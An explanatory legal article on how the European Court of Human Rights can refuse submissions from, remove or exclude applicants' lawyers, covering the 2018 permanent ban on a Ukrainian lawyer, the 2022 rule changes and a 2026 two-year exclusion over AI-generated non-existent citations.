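# The European Court of Human Rights' power to exclude lawyers, and its two-year bar over AI-generated citations in 2026

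## Who speaks for applicants before the European Court of Human Rights?

On 13 November 2026 the President of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing or assisting anyone before the Court for two years. The Court's Registry announced in *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026) that she had used AI tools to draft written arguments that cited non-existent cases and misdescribed real ones. The President acted under Rule 44D of the Rules of Court, the procedural rules that the Court's judges adopt and amend.

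### The Court and the people who complain to it

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, France, deals with alleged violations of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty. The member States of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation separate from the European Union, set up the Court in 1959. Among other things, the Convention protects the right to life, a fair hearing, private and family life and freedom of expression, and prohibits torture. The Court has one judge for each State that has ratified the Convention. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe elects each judge from three candidates proposed by a State, for a single nine-year term. Judges sit as individuals rather than as delegates of the State that proposed them.

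Any person, company, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals may complain to the Court that a State has violated their rights under the Convention. The complaint is called an application, and the person or body making it is the applicant. Applicants can be of any nationality, so foreigners living in a State or passing through it can complain about their treatment there. The complaint must concern a State that has ratified the Convention. The Court rejects complaints against private individuals, and nobody can complain to it directly about a decision of a European Union institution. States may also bring cases against one another, but individuals have lodged almost all applications since the Court began work, according to its introductory booklet, *The ECHR in 50 questions*.

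An applicant can turn to the Court only after taking the complaint through the courts of the country concerned, normally up to the highest one, and must apply within four months of the final decision. The applicant must also be personally a victim of the alleged violation and have suffered a significant disadvantage from it. The great majority of applications fail on one of these admissibility conditions, and the Court never considers the substance of the complaint. The Court charges no fees. The queue is long, with about 53,450 cases pending in early 2026, 11% fewer than a year before, according to ECHR Blog's *The Court's Annual Report and Opening of the Judicial Year* (2026).

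### From application form to judgment

To start a case, an applicant downloads a form from the website of the European Court of Human Rights, prints it, signs it and posts it to Strasbourg. The Court warns in *Apply to the Court* that sending a fax does not stop the four-month time limit from running. Rule 47 of the Court's *Rules of Court* (2025) requires the form to include a concise account of the facts, the alleged violations and how the applicant has met the admissibility conditions. The applicant may add up to 20 pages. The Court will not normally examine an incomplete form.

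The President of the Court then assigns the application to one of the Court's five Sections, which are administrative divisions of the judges. A single judge can dismiss an application that is plainly inadmissible, and that decision is final. A Committee of three judges can rule on a complaint that the Court's case-law already covers, if they are unanimous. Other cases generally go to a Chamber, which consists of the Section's President, the judge elected in respect of the State concerned, and five other judges whom the Section President designates in rotation.

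If the complaint seems to call for an answer, the Chamber or the President of the Section gives notice of it to the State's government. Lawyers call this step "communication". Until then, the applicant has dealt mainly with the Court, but now the applicant also faces an opposing party. The Court may first give the two sides 12 weeks to seek a friendly settlement, in which the State usually pays a sum of money and the case ends. If they don't settle, the government files written arguments, called observations, and the applicant replies with their own.

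Written observations matter most in a Strasbourg case, because the Court rarely holds public hearings and the judges usually decide on the papers. After communication, both sides must write in English or French unless the President of the Chamber permits another language. Observations that arrive after the time-limit are left out of the file unless the President decides otherwise.

The Chamber then gives judgment. Either side has three months to ask for a rehearing by the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, but a panel of five judges grants these requests only exceptionally. Without a rehearing, the judgment becomes final. A State that loses must comply, and the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe supervises compliance. The Court tries to deal with cases within three years, but the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), the association of Europe's national bars, warns in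 *The European Court of Human Rights Questions & Answers for Lawyers* (2023) that even the most serious cases seldom finish in under three years.

### When an applicant needs a representative, and who may be one

Applicants do not need a lawyer to apply, because Rule 36 § 1 lets them present their applications themselves or through a representative. Once the Court has notified the State, Rule 36 § 2 provides that the applicant "should" have a representative, unless the President of the Chamber decides otherwise. At a hearing, Rule 36 § 3 says the applicant "must" be represented. The President of the Chamber can let applicants plead their own case there only exceptionally, if necessary with help from a lawyer or other approved person. The introductory booklet says that a lawyer "becomes necessary" after notification, which fairly describes what applicants should expect but leaves out the President's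 discretion. Legal aid may also become available after notification.

Rule 36 § 4 (a) then settles who may do the job after notification. The representative must be either

- an advocate authorised to practise in any State that has ratified the Convention and resident in the territory of one of those States; or
- any other person whom the President of the Chamber approves.

Under the first route, the advocate need not come from the State that the applicant is complaining about, so a lawyer admitted and living in Bucharest can act in a case against France. The second route allows people who are not practising lawyers to act, but only with one judge's consent.

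Rule 45 § 3 requires a written authority to act for an applicant, and the Court expects proof that the alleged victim gave the representative specific and explicit instructions. It has made exceptions for people who could not give instructions, as when an association applied on behalf of a severely disabled man who had died in state care.

National bars and other national authorities license lawyers under their own law, and the Court takes their decision as its starting point. The Court keeps no list of approved lawyers and does not license them, so it cannot disbar anyone. It can refuse to let a lawyer act in Strasbourg, but the national authorities decide whether that person may go on appearing before the courts in Iași or Kyiv.

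Some restrictions on representatives are based on their past work at the European Court of Human Rights rather than on misconduct. Former judges may never represent a party in a case that began before they left office, and must wait two years before taking on later cases. The Court has also revised its conditions for former members of the Registry, its legal and administrative staff, who want to represent applicants. In its *Revised Practice Direction on the Institution of proceedings* (2026), the Court presented the change as a safeguard against conflicts of interest. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

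Governments have a separate arrangement. Under Rule 35 each State acts through an Agent, who may have advocates or advisers to help.

### The President of a Chamber and the President of the Court

The word "President" in the Rules of Court can mean several different judges, and two of them matter for the exclusion of lawyers.

The President of the Chamber leads the seven judges who examine a case. This is ordinarily the President of the Section, whom all the Court's judges elect for two years. The President of the Chamber holds most of the day-to-day power over representation. He or she approves representatives who are not advocates, allows applicants to represent themselves, sets time-limits, and can order a representative removed from the case.

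The judges also elect the President of the Court for three years, and the current one, Mattias Guyomar, took office on 30 May 2025, according to the Court's *Presidency of the Court*. The President directs the Court's work and administration and presides over the Grand Chamber. Rule 9 § 3 keeps the President out of Chamber cases, except those that concern the State in respect of which he or she was elected. Only the President of the Court can order a general exclusion, which bars a person from representing or assisting any party before the Court. The President will therefore usually not have sat in the case that led to the order, and must rely on the Chamber for an account of what went wrong.

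### The duty to cooperate

Rule 44A, which the judges added on 13 December 2004, obliges the parties to cooperate fully in the conduct of the proceedings. In particular, they must take any action within their power that the Court considers necessary for the proper administration of justice. Under Rule 44B, if a party disobeys an order about the conduct of the case, the President of the Chamber may take any steps he or she considers appropriate. Under Rule 44C, if a party withholds evidence or relevant information, the Court may draw its own inferences.

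All three rules refer to parties, which Rule 1 defines as the applicant or the State, without mentioning representatives. Representatives' duties come mainly from the Court's decisions and the ethical codes of their profession. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Practical Guide on Admissibility Criteria* (2026), the Registry summarises the Court's position that lawyers must show "a high level of professional prudence" and cooperate meaningfully with the Court, which includes not bringing complaints without merit and following the procedural rules and professional ethics. The Registry cites a single decision for this passage, *Ferrara and Others v. Italy* (2023).

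Under the same guide, applicants are entirely responsible for their lawyer's conduct before the Court. Anything the lawyer does or fails to do is, in principle, attributed to the applicant. An applicant can therefore lose a case because of observations that the lawyer filed and the applicant never read.

### Case-law, HUDOC and invented citations

Observations are full of references to earlier judgments because the Convention's articles are short and general, and the detail comes from how the Court has interpreted them over more than six decades. The CCBE notes that the Court usually considers itself bound by its previous interpretations, so a representative who can cite a judgment on similar facts has a strong argument. The CCBE also advises lawyers who rely on this case-law in national courts to cite the specific paragraphs, as the Registry does in its own guides. A typical full reference,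 such as *Jeronovičs v. Latvia* [GC], no. 44898/10, § 109, 5 July 2016, gives the applicant and the State, "[GC]" to show that the Grand Chamber decided the case, the application number, the paragraph and the date.

Anyone can check such a reference in HUDOC, the Court's public database, which holds the judgments and decisions of the Grand Chamber, the Chambers and the Committees. It also includes press releases since 1999 and summaries of cases that the Court has communicated to governments. The Court does not publish single-judge decisions, and Committee decisions appear only from April 2010, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *HUDOC database*. For an alleged Chamber or Grand Chamber judgment, though, a failed search by name and application number strongly suggests a problem with the reference.

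AI text tools produce such references because the language models behind them, including those in ChatGPT, write by repeatedly calculating which word or part of a word is likely to come next, based on patterns in their training text. This process does not check citations against a register of real judgments. Legal citations are easy to imitate because they all have the same few components in the same order, so a model can produce one with a plausible surname, a plausible number and a paragraph that no judge wrote. The risk is greater for obscure cases, which appear rarely in the training text. Some tools search the web or a legal database before they write, which makes wholly fictitious cases less likely, but they can still cite a real judgment for a proposition it does not support. A reference to a case or passage that an AI tool has invented is called a hallucinated citation.

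The Czech Constitutional Court had also faced this problem. A Czech lawyer filed a constitutional complaint citing 12 decisions of that court and the Strasbourg Court, and the judges found that a substantial portion of them did not exist. They fined the lawyer, which the court had done in only four cases in its history, according to IRPA's *The Czech Constitutional Court imposed a fine on a lawyer*.

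### Two ways to end a case without deciding the complaint

The Court can also act against the application itself when something goes wrong on the applicant's side. Two of its powers to do so come up repeatedly in cases about representatives' conduct.

Article 35 § 3 (a) of the Convention requires the Court to declare an application inadmissible if it considers it an abuse of the right of application. The Court understands abuse as the harmful use of a right for purposes other than those for which it exists. In practice this means conduct that is manifestly contrary to the purpose of the right to apply and that impedes the Court's work or the proper conduct of the case. The Registry's admissibility guide sorts the cases into five groups:

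- misleading the Court, for instance with a false identity or forged documents;
- offensive language;
- breaking the confidentiality of settlement talks;
- applications that are manifestly vexatious or have no real purpose;
- certain misconduct in the national proceedings that is directly connected with the case in Strasbourg.

Rejection on this ground is exceptional. A weak argument is not an abuse, even if the judges reject it. When the allegation is deceit, the Court must establish with sufficient certainty that someone intended to mislead it. Hallucinated citations therefore don't fit easily in the first group, since a lawyer who never checked them may have believed they were real.

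Striking out, under Article 37, means removing an application from the Court's list of cases without ruling on the complaint. Often no one is at fault, as when the parties reach a friendly settlement, or when an applicant dies and no close relative or other person with a legitimate interest wishes to continue. The Court may also strike out a case when an applicant stops pursuing it, loses touch with the representative, or withholds relevant information. It will continue examining the application, however, if respect for human rights requires it. The Court can also put a case back on the list in exceptional circumstances, whereas an applicant cannot appeal against a decision that the application is inadmissible.

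Both measures apply to the applicant. A representative whose conduct led to either measure can still file applications for other clients, unless the Court separately uses its powers over representatives.

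## Why was a Ukrainian lawyer barred permanently in 2018, and did the rules then allow it?

Until 2022 the Court's powers over representatives came mainly from two short provisions of the Rules of Court, Rule 36 § 4 (b) and Rule 44D. On 4 December 2018 the Court relied on Rule 36 § 4 (b) to permanently ban a Ukrainian lawyer, Nataliya Tselovalnichenko, from representing or assisting applicants. It announced the ban in a press release of a few paragraphs. The Ukrainian bar protested two days later, and a legal scholar argued in February 2019 that the rules contained no such penalty. The Court gave a fuller account only in late 2019 and 2020, when it ruled on some of her clients' cases.

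### The rules before 2022

The last edition of the Rules before they were rewritten dates from 1 August 2021. According to the European Court of Human Rights' notes in that edition, the judges last amended Rule 36 on 7 July 2003 and inserted Rule 44D on 13 December 2004. Both rules therefore had the same wording in 2018, when the Court banned Tselovalnichenko, as in the 2021 edition.

Rule 36 § 4 (b) allowed the President of the Chamber to direct, "in exceptional circumstances and at any stage of the procedure", that a representative "may no longer represent or assist the applicant" and that the applicant should look for another one. The President first had to consider that the circumstances or the representative's conduct justified this.

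Rule 44D, headed "Inappropriate submissions by a party", covered the representatives of both States and applicants. It applied to "abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or prolix submissions". Prolix means long-winded, so a representative could break the rule just by writing too much. Even without exceptional circumstances, the President of the Chamber could exclude the representative "from the proceedings", refuse all or part of the submissions, or make any other order he or she thought appropriate.

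Both provisions concerned the case at hand. Under Rule 36 § 4 (b), the President of the Chamber could order a representative to stop acting for "the applicant", in the singular, and direct that applicant to find a replacement, which presupposes a client with a case before the Court. Rule 44D allowed the President to exclude a representative from "the proceedings". Neither provision mentioned the representative's other clients, future applications or a permanent ban. Neither required the President to hear the representative first or give reasons, and neither provided for an appeal.

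Rule 36 § 4 (b) was also limited to representatives appointed under § 4 (a), which dealt with representation at a hearing or after the Court had notified the State of the application. Most applications never reach either stage. But the words "at any stage of the procedure" suggest a wider reach, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the President could remove a representative before the State had been notified.

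### Tselovalnichenko's earlier cases

Tselovalnichenko came from Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine, and practised in Kyiv. Armed pro-Russian groups began seizing official buildings in the east in April 2014, and the fighting that followed led to many complaints to the Court. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing the news outlet European Pravda, reported that specialists knew her for trying to "flood" the Court with applications about the war, and that the Court had rejected the vast majority of them as inadmissible.

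The European Court of Human Rights decided two of these applications in *Lisnyy and Others v. Ukraine and Russia* (2016). One client complained that shelling had destroyed his mother's house, along with 35,000 US dollars in cash. He sent the Court a copy of his passport and photographs of a destroyed house. The other client complained of shell damage to his home and sent only a copy of his passport. The Chamber rejected both complaints because neither man had offered any evidence that he owned or lived in the house, or explained why he could not get such evidence. The judges acknowledged that people in a war zone may struggle to obtain documents, and said they would have been more lenient if the applicants had argued this.

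Ganna Yudkivska, one of the judges in *Lisnyy*, described the wider problem in a remark that UNIAN also reported. She said that more than 100 people had complained about destroyed homes, and that an applicant would typically send a passport copy and a photograph of "some destroyed house" with nothing to connect the two.

The judges in *Lisnyy* did not accuse anyone of deceit. Badly supported applications waste the Court's time and may lose clients their cases, but the Court gave other reasons for banning Tselovalnichenko.

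### Letters from offices that no longer existed

Most of what the public knows about the ban comes from *Chepelenko and Others v. Ukraine*, which a Committee of the European Court of Human Rights adopted on 28 January 2020. It concerned five applications that Tselovalnichenko had lodged in 2017. The applicants had won cases against public bodies in Ukrainian courts between 2009 and 2011, and complained that the authorities had still not complied with the rulings.

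They needed to show that the judgments were still unenforced when they applied to Strasbourg, so each file contained a letter confirming this, apparently from a Ukrainian public office. The Court checked the offices against the State register and government resolutions and found that all five had closed, changed their names or lost their functions before the dates on the letters.

| Applicant | Office named on the letter | Date on the letter | What had happened to the office |
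|---|---|---|---|
| Chepelenko, Luhansk | Pension Fund, Zhovtnevyy district | 4 January 2017 | Another department had its functions from 16 June 2015 |
| Opanasenko, Bila Tserkva | Pension Fund, Bila Tserkva | 4 January 2017 | Merged and renamed from 28 December 2016 |
| Yushchenko, Fastiv | Pension Fund, Fastiv | 25 December 2016 | Renamed from 31 December 2015 |
| Volkov, Luhansk | State Bailiffs' Service, Zhovtnevyy district | 10 July 2017 | Wound up on 4 May 2006 |
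| Sulimenko, Luhansk | Labour and Social Security, Leninskyy district | 8 November 2017 | Wound up on 20 January 2014 |

The letters had other oddities. Three had handwritten dates. The letters from Bila Tserkva and Fastiv purported to answer requests that the applicants had sent in 2013, more than three years earlier. The bailiffs' letter, dated 2017, described the state of enforcement in June 2012.

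The evidence from Bila Tserkva is weaker than that from Luhansk. The Bila Tserkva office had changed its name only a week earlier, so a clerk could have written the letter on old headed paper. That explanation does not work for the bailiffs' office in Luhansk, which according to the register had closed three years before the court judgment. The Committee considered whether the Luhansk offices might have registered again as new bodies, but reasoned that they should still have moved to government-controlled territory, because the Ukrainian government had ordered all State bodies to leave the separatist-held areas by 1 December 2014. The Committee did not discuss whether people working under the separatist authorities had kept using the old names.

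### The warning, the reply and the ban

The Court asked Tselovalnichenko for the originals of four of the letters. In the fifth case, Sulimenko's, she had already sent what appeared to be an original.

Her answers varied from client to client. On 24 April 2017 she asked for more time in Opanasenko's case, received it and never replied. The same day she told the Court, without giving details, that Yushchenko had lost interest in her application. In letters of 22 May 2017 and 1 March 2018 she maintained that she had sent the originals in Chepelenko's and Volkov's cases at the start. The Committee later described these documents as "obviously copies".

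On 20 February 2018, the Court wrote to her again. It repeated its request for originals, invited her to comment on whether the documents were authentic, and warned her that Rule 36 § 4 (b) allowed it to bar a lawyer from representing applicants.

The Court received her reply on 21 March. Tselovalnichenko explained that her practice was not to meet her clients. They sent her their documents by post, and she forwarded them to the Court. She said she could not verify what her clients told her, and she thought that the Court and the Ukrainian State should check whether the authorities had enforced the judgments.

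If this was true, somebody else may have produced the letters and Tselovalnichenko may have passed them on without looking at them closely. But she did not explain how closed offices could have written them, even after the Court pointed out the problem. Her account is also hard to reconcile with her having clients in Luhansk, where the Ukrainian postal service had stopped operating on 24 July 2014. Those clients could have posted their papers from somewhere else, but the Committee did not address this.

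More than eight months later, on 4 December 2018, the Court permanently barred her in pending and future applications. It referred to her "fraudulent and abusive behaviour" in the five cases in *Chepelenko* and in others.

The press release followed on 12 December, and the website ECHRCaseLaw reproduced it in *Unprecedented lifelong exclusion of a Ukrainian lawyer*. The Court gave two grounds. In a number of applications, Tselovalnichenko had submitted documents with "obvious signs of forgery". In several others, she had applied on behalf of people who had died, without telling the Court of their deaths. The Court also asked the Ukrainian Government to inform the Ukrainian National Bar Association of its decision and reasons.

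The European Court of Human Rights treated the ban as an administrative matter. Its case-law bulletin for that month, *Note d'information 224* (2018), listed the ban under "Court news", alongside the launch of HUDOC in Georgian, rather than among the summaries of judgments and decisions.

### What happened to her clients

The ban left Tselovalnichenko's clients without a representative. In the press release, the Court said it would write to the clients it could reach by post, using their last known home address. It asked the media to publicise the decision to inform people it could not reach by post and anyone thinking of applying. Clients whose cases the Court had already notified to the Government had to find a new representative. The others could appoint one immediately or wait until they needed one.

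Three of the five applicants in *Chepelenko*, aged between about 59 and 76, lived in Luhansk, a city outside the Ukrainian government's control. They had given the Court only postal addresses, and letters from Strasbourg could not reach them. The Court depended on a news report reaching them instead. None of the three ever contacted the Court.

The Committee also justified closing their cases on the ground that a lawyer's conduct is essentially a matter between the lawyer and the client, so Tselovalnichenko should have told her clients about the Court's requests and her own ban. This is hard to accept, because the Court had just found her guilty of fraudulent behaviour and then relied on her to tell the people her behaviour had harmed.

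The Committee struck out the three Luhansk applications under Article 37 § 1 (c) of the Convention, which applies when the Court finds it no longer justified to continue. The suspect letters were the only evidence on the central point, and the remaining papers neither confirmed nor contradicted the complaints. The Committee struck out the other two applications under Article 37 § 1 (a) because Opanasenko and Yushchenko no longer seemed to want to pursue them. Both had received registered letters from the Court in spring 2019 but had not answered.

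The Committee did not find that any of the five applicants had known about false documents, and it did not reject their applications as an abuse. The Court can restore a struck-out case to its list, so the clients in Luhansk could still ask it to restore theirs if they learned that the cases had been struck out.

### An application in the name of a dead woman

The clearest evidence of forgery is in *Beskryla v. Ukraine*, which another Committee of the European Court of Human Rights adopted on 5 November 2019. On 1 February 2017, Tselovalnichenko had lodged an application about another unenforced judgment on behalf of Sofiya Beskryla, a pensioner from Bila Tserkva. Beskryla had died on 24 July 2015, but the form had a signature in the applicant's box dated the day it was lodged.

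The file also contained a letter from the Bila Tserkva Pension Fund, dated 17 January 2017, according to which Beskryla was still receiving a disability pension. The Court asked for the original in March 2017. Tselovalnichenko replied on 24 April that Beskryla, who had by then been dead for 21 months, had lost interest in the application. She gave the Court the same explanation about Yushchenko that day.

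The Court learned that Beskryla was dead two years later, when it wrote to her address and her son answered. He had inherited the right to the money that the Ukrainian court had awarded, and he wanted to continue the case. The Committee refused. It found that the application was intentionally based on a false claim that Beskryla was alive, and that the authority form was "necessarily forged", without saying who had forged it. It rejected the application as an abuse, even though it had not blamed the son for anything.

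*Beskryla* supports the Court's description of Tselovalnichenko's conduct, but the death in that case cannot have been one of the reasons for the ban, because the son wrote to the Court on 27 April 2019, nearly five months after the decision to ban her. The dead clients mentioned in the press release must have been other people, and neither *Beskryla* nor *Chepelenko* identifies them.

Submitting a forged authority in a dead applicant's name did not necessarily lead to a ban. In *Sevruk v. Ukraine* (2020), a relative representing an applicant submitted an authority dated almost six years after the applicant's death. A Committee of the Court rejected the application as an abuse, citing *Beskryla*, but mentioned no measure against the relative. This is only one case, and the relative had apparently acted for a single family. Tselovalnichenko was a professional with many clients, and the Court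 stressed that the problems recurred in a number of her cases.

### The objections

The Bar Council of Ukraine protested on 14 December 2018, accusing the Court of applying a "presumption of guilt" to lawyers and announcing that it would take the matter to the CCBE (Ukrainian National Bar Association, *BCU will appeal to the CCBE*, 2018). Ukrainian law requires national courts to apply the Strasbourg Court's practice, and the Council feared that a Ukrainian judge might cite the decision as authority for dismissing any lawyer from a case. The Council was working from the press release and made its criticism conditional on the decision matching it.

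Tselovalnichenko gave her side in *European Court of Human Rights*, a 2019 special issue of the Ukrainian newspaper Pravdoshukach devoted to attacking the Court. She said that the Court had not told her the details of the alleged misconduct, that she had been unable to defend herself and that she could not appeal. She suspected that the bar was revenge for her support of mass applications about the war. According to the newspaper, nearly 200 of her clients had pending applications.

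The most detailed legal criticism came from Leyla-Denisa Obreja, a human rights scholar and lawyer, in *ECtHR Orders Permanent Ban*. Obreja found three requirements in Rule 36 § 4 (b): there had to be exceptional circumstances, the President of the Chamber had to make the order, and the order had to fit the procedure the rule described.

On the first, Obreja noted that the rules did not define exceptional circumstances. She also doubted that the Court, which cannot conduct criminal investigations, had the authority to declare a document forged. On the second, the press release named neither a judge nor a Chamber, so nobody could check whether the right person had decided. Her main objection, on the third, was that the rules allowed a representative's removal from a particular case but did not mention a permanent ban. The rule used was about "the applicant", and the President of a particular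 Chamber applied it at some stage of a particular case. She concluded that the decision was probably *ultra vires*, or beyond the Court's powers.

Obreja also considered the best alternative basis, the power in Rule 44D to make "any other order". She conceded that those words, read broadly, might cover a ban, but she thought that they too applied only to the proceedings in which the representative had misbehaved.

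Obreja then examined the safeguards for lawyers facing discipline or exclusion. A Council of Europe recommendation of 2000 asks States to let lawyers take part in disciplinary proceedings against them and seek judicial review. The Court of Justice of the European Union must hear a lawyer and give a reasoned order before excluding them from a case. The International Criminal Court's code of conduct provides for a disciplinary board and a right of reply. Obreja found no comparable provisions at the International Court of Justice or the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. She asked why the Strasbourg Court had not simply refused to consider the suspect documents, and urged it to write proper rules on temporary and permanent bans.

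### Which objections survive

Obreja and the Bar Council wrote before the Court had published *Beskryla* and *Chepelenko*. *Chepelenko* contradicts the complaint that Tselovalnichenko had no chance to respond. It records repeated requests for originals over about a year, an explicit question about authenticity, a warning that named the relevant rule, and her written answer. She knew what was wrong with the letters and that she might lose the right to appear in Strasbourg. Obreja had inferred from the press release that the Court had not respected the usual safeguards, but acknowledged that she could not tell whether Tselovalnichenko had taken part in the proceedings.

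Part of the complaint still stands, though. As the Committee describes it, the warning mentioned the suspect documents but not the dead clients, who formed the second ground for the ban, or the possibility that the ban would be permanent. The Court may have raised these points in correspondence on other files. If it did not, Tselovalnichenko answered only one of the two grounds.

The Bar Council's phrase "presumption of guilt" is also too strong, because the Court had specific reasons to doubt the letters and asked for an explanation before it acted. The Council had a better point about the standard of proof. The Committee in *Chepelenko* found "serious doubt" about whether the documents were authentic, and held that Tselovalnichenko had failed to dispel it. That is enough to set aside evidence, but it does not prove that she forged the letters or knew they were false, yet the Court had publicly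 called her behaviour fraudulent. The deception in *Beskryla* is stronger evidence of fraud, but the Court had not discovered it when it imposed the ban.

Obreja's doubt about the Court's authority to find forgery is less convincing. Any court has to decide whether documents are genuine, and it can do so without convicting anyone. The Court could tell without a police investigation that Beskryla had not signed a form 18 months after her death. Refusing to consider the letters, as Obreja suggested, would have dealt with the five applications but not with later ones. Tselovalnichenko had told the Court that she forwarded whatever her clients sent her, and gave no sign of intending to stop.

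The Bar Council feared that national judges would copy the decision, but Rule 36 governs only representation in Strasbourg, and the Court never published a ruling that a Ukrainian judge could apply. The Court's request that the Government inform the bar association threatened her work in Ukraine more directly, because the association could then look into her conduct under its own rules.

The lack of published reasons remains a serious objection. When Pravdoshukach asked for the text of the decision, the Court's Press Unit replied that it was "an internal decision of a procedural nature", which the Court does not normally publish. *Chepelenko* gave much of the background 13 months later, but only because the Committee had to explain why it was closing five cases. It did not explain why the Court chose a permanent ban over a temporary one, or how many cases the Court had taken into account.

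The Press Unit added that the Court had taken "this kind of decision" before when it found a representative's conduct problematic. Journalists and Obreja had called the ban unprecedented. The two statements may be compatible, since the Press Unit may have meant removals from individual cases. The Court does not normally publish these decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how many permanent bans, if any, came before this one.

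It is also unclear who made the decision. Rule 36 § 4 (b) gave the power to the President of the Chamber. In the press release and in both later decisions, the Court wrote only that "the Court" had decided. Under Rule 1, that term could mean the full assembly of judges, a Section, a Chamber, a Committee or a single judge. The rules gave Tselovalnichenko no way to challenge the ban or to ask the Court to lift it later.

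The later decisions did not provide a legal basis for banning Tselovalnichenko from future cases. The Court had a reasonable argument for a ban in pending cases. Rule 52 § 3 gave the President of a Section the powers of a Chamber President until a Chamber was formed, so one judge could have removed Tselovalnichenko from every case in that Section, if Rule 36 § 4 (b) applied before the Court had notified the State. But future applications had no applicant, Chamber or procedure yet, and Rule 36 § 4 (b) required an order about a particular applicant's representation.

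The Court had a practical reason to do more than remove Tselovalnichenko from her existing cases. She could otherwise have lodged new ones the next day for new clients who knew nothing of her record, and the Registry would have had to catch each false document again. Arguably, a court must have some implied power to protect itself against this, even if its rules do not mention it. But the Court did not make that argument publicly. It cited Rule 36 § 4 (b) each time, without explaining how a rule about one applicant's representative could support a ban covering all applicants. The judges could also have amended the Rules first, but they did not add an express power to impose general exclusions until 2022, more than three years after they had banned her.

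## What do the rules allow now?

The judges of the European Court of Human Rights amended Rules 36 and 44D of the *Rules of Court* on 7 February 2022. The current rules allow three measures against a representative. The mildest affects only what the representative has written or said in one case, and the most severe bars the representative from every case before the Court.

| Measure | Who decides | Ground | Who must have a chance to comment | Reach |
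|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing submissions, Rule 36 § 4 (b) | President of the Chamber | Abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or prolix submissions | Nobody | All or part of the submissions |
| Removal from one case, Rule 36 § 4 (c) | President of the Chamber | Exceptional circumstances, where the situation or the representative's conduct justifies it | The representative | The case at hand |
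| General exclusion, Rule 44D | President of the Court, on a Chamber's proposal | Exceptional circumstances, where the person's conduct justifies it | The person, and any Government and bar association concerned | All cases, for a definite or indefinite period |

The Court does not have to use these measures in order. It can exclude a representative without first refusing their submissions or removing them from a case. Neither rule prevents it from taking more than one measure over the same conduct.

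### Refusing submissions

Rule 36 § 4 (b) lets the President of the Chamber refuse all or part of a representative's submissions, or make any other order he or she considers appropriate. The Rules use "submissions" for written argument, including observations, and for oral argument at a hearing. The President does not need exceptional circumstances, and does not have to ask for comments or give reasons.

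The word "misleading" describes the submissions, not the writer's state of mind. Observations that cite an invented judgment could therefore fall under the rule even if the representative believed the judgment existed. The rule applies "without prejudice to Article 35 § 3 of the Convention", so the Court can refuse the observations and still reject the whole application as an abuse.

It is less clear what "any other order" covers. The President could presumably ask for a shorter or corrected version of the observations, but the power to remove the representative is more doubtful. The old Rule 44D expressly allowed the President to exclude a representative for the same kinds of submissions, and the judges deleted those words when they moved the provision to Rule 36. If the phrase still covered removal, the President could use it to avoid the stricter conditions in Rule 36 § 4 (c), which would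 make those conditions largely pointless.

A refusal disadvantages the applicant, because the Chamber may then decide the case without some or all of the applicant's arguments. The rule does not give the applicant a right to file new ones.

### Removal from one case

Under Rule 36 § 4 (c), the President of the Chamber may direct that a representative can no longer represent or assist the applicant "in those proceedings". The reason can be the representative's conduct or "the circumstances", so misconduct is not required. The rule gives no examples, but a lawyer might have to leave after falling seriously ill, or because two clients in the same case turn out to have opposing interests.

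The representative must have an opportunity to comment before an exclusion order is made. The applicant has no such right, although the order removes a lawyer they chose. The applicant may not know that exclusion is being considered. Under Rule 37 § 1, a letter from the Court to a party's advocate counts as a letter to the party, so the Court can write to a lawyer about that lawyer's removal and treat the client as informed.

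Once the President has made the order, the applicant "should seek alternative representation". The rule sets no deadline for this and does not oblige the Court to help. The President of the Chamber can, however, use Rule 36 § 2 to allow the applicant to continue without a representative.

The rule applies "at any stage of the proceedings in the examination of an application", but still only to a representative appointed under Rule 36 § 4 (a). The 2022 amendment therefore did not settle whether the President can remove a lawyer before the Court has notified the State of the application.

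### General exclusion, step by step

An exclusion under Rule 44D starts with a Chamber, which must send the President of the Court a proposal with reasons. A single judge or a Committee cannot make the proposal, so a Chamber would have to take up any misconduct that came to light in one of their cases. The President cannot start the process alone either.

The person concerned must be able to submit comments, as must "any Government concerned" and "any Bar Association concerned". The rule does not define "concerned", so when a lawyer from one country acts in a case against another, both Governments might qualify. The rule does not list the lawyer's clients among those entitled to comment, and it does not provide for an oral hearing.

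Before imposing the two-year bar of November 2026, the Court invited comments from the lawyer, the Romanian Government, the Romanian National Bar Association and the Iași Bar Association, according to its press release of 18 November. The Iași association did not reply, but this did not delay the decision because Rule 44D requires only an opportunity to comment. The Court also circulated the comments and invited replies, although the rule does not require this second round.

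The President of the Court then decides, and must find both exceptional circumstances and conduct that warrants exclusion. Circumstances alone can justify removing a representative from one case, but exclusion also requires misconduct. Under the rule, the President "may" exclude the person, so the Chamber's proposal is not binding, but the text does not make clear whether the President can set a longer or shorter period than the one proposed. The decision must include reasons. In 2026 the Chamber proposed two years and the President approved.

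Two judicial bodies thus normally take part, but their membership can overlap. If the misconduct occurred in a Chamber case concerning the State for which the President was elected, the President would sit in that Chamber and could help draft the proposal, then rule on it. Rule 44D makes no special provision for this.

An exclusion may last for a definite or indefinite period. An indefinite exclusion is not necessarily permanent, because the excluded person can ask the President to lift it.

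While an exclusion lasts, the excluded person may not represent or assist "a party before the Court". The Romanian lawyer's exclusion applies to both pending and future applications, according to the French press release, the European Court of Human Rights' *Une avocate roumaine interdite pendant deux ans de représenter des requérants* (2026). The English version did not specify whether it covered cases she had already begun. A general exclusion can therefore affect clients who had nothing to do with the case that led to it. Under Rule 36 § 4 (c), the applicant is at least told to look for another representative, but Rule 44D contains no provision for clients. In the Romanian case, the applicants had a second representative, whom the exclusion did not affect.

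The words "a party" in Rule 44D may also leave a gap. The Court often allows organisations and other outsiders to comment on a case as third parties, and the Rules define "party" and "third party" separately. Rule 29 bars temporary judges from representing "any party or third party in any capacity". Rule 44D mentions only a party, so on a literal reading an excluded lawyer could still draft comments for a human rights organisation that intervenes in someone else's case. Third parties generally need permission to take part, unless they are the applicant's own State or the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, and the President might well refuse it if an excluded lawyer were involved.

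After the decision, the Court must inform the excluded person and any Government and bar association concerned. In 2026 it also informed the applicants.

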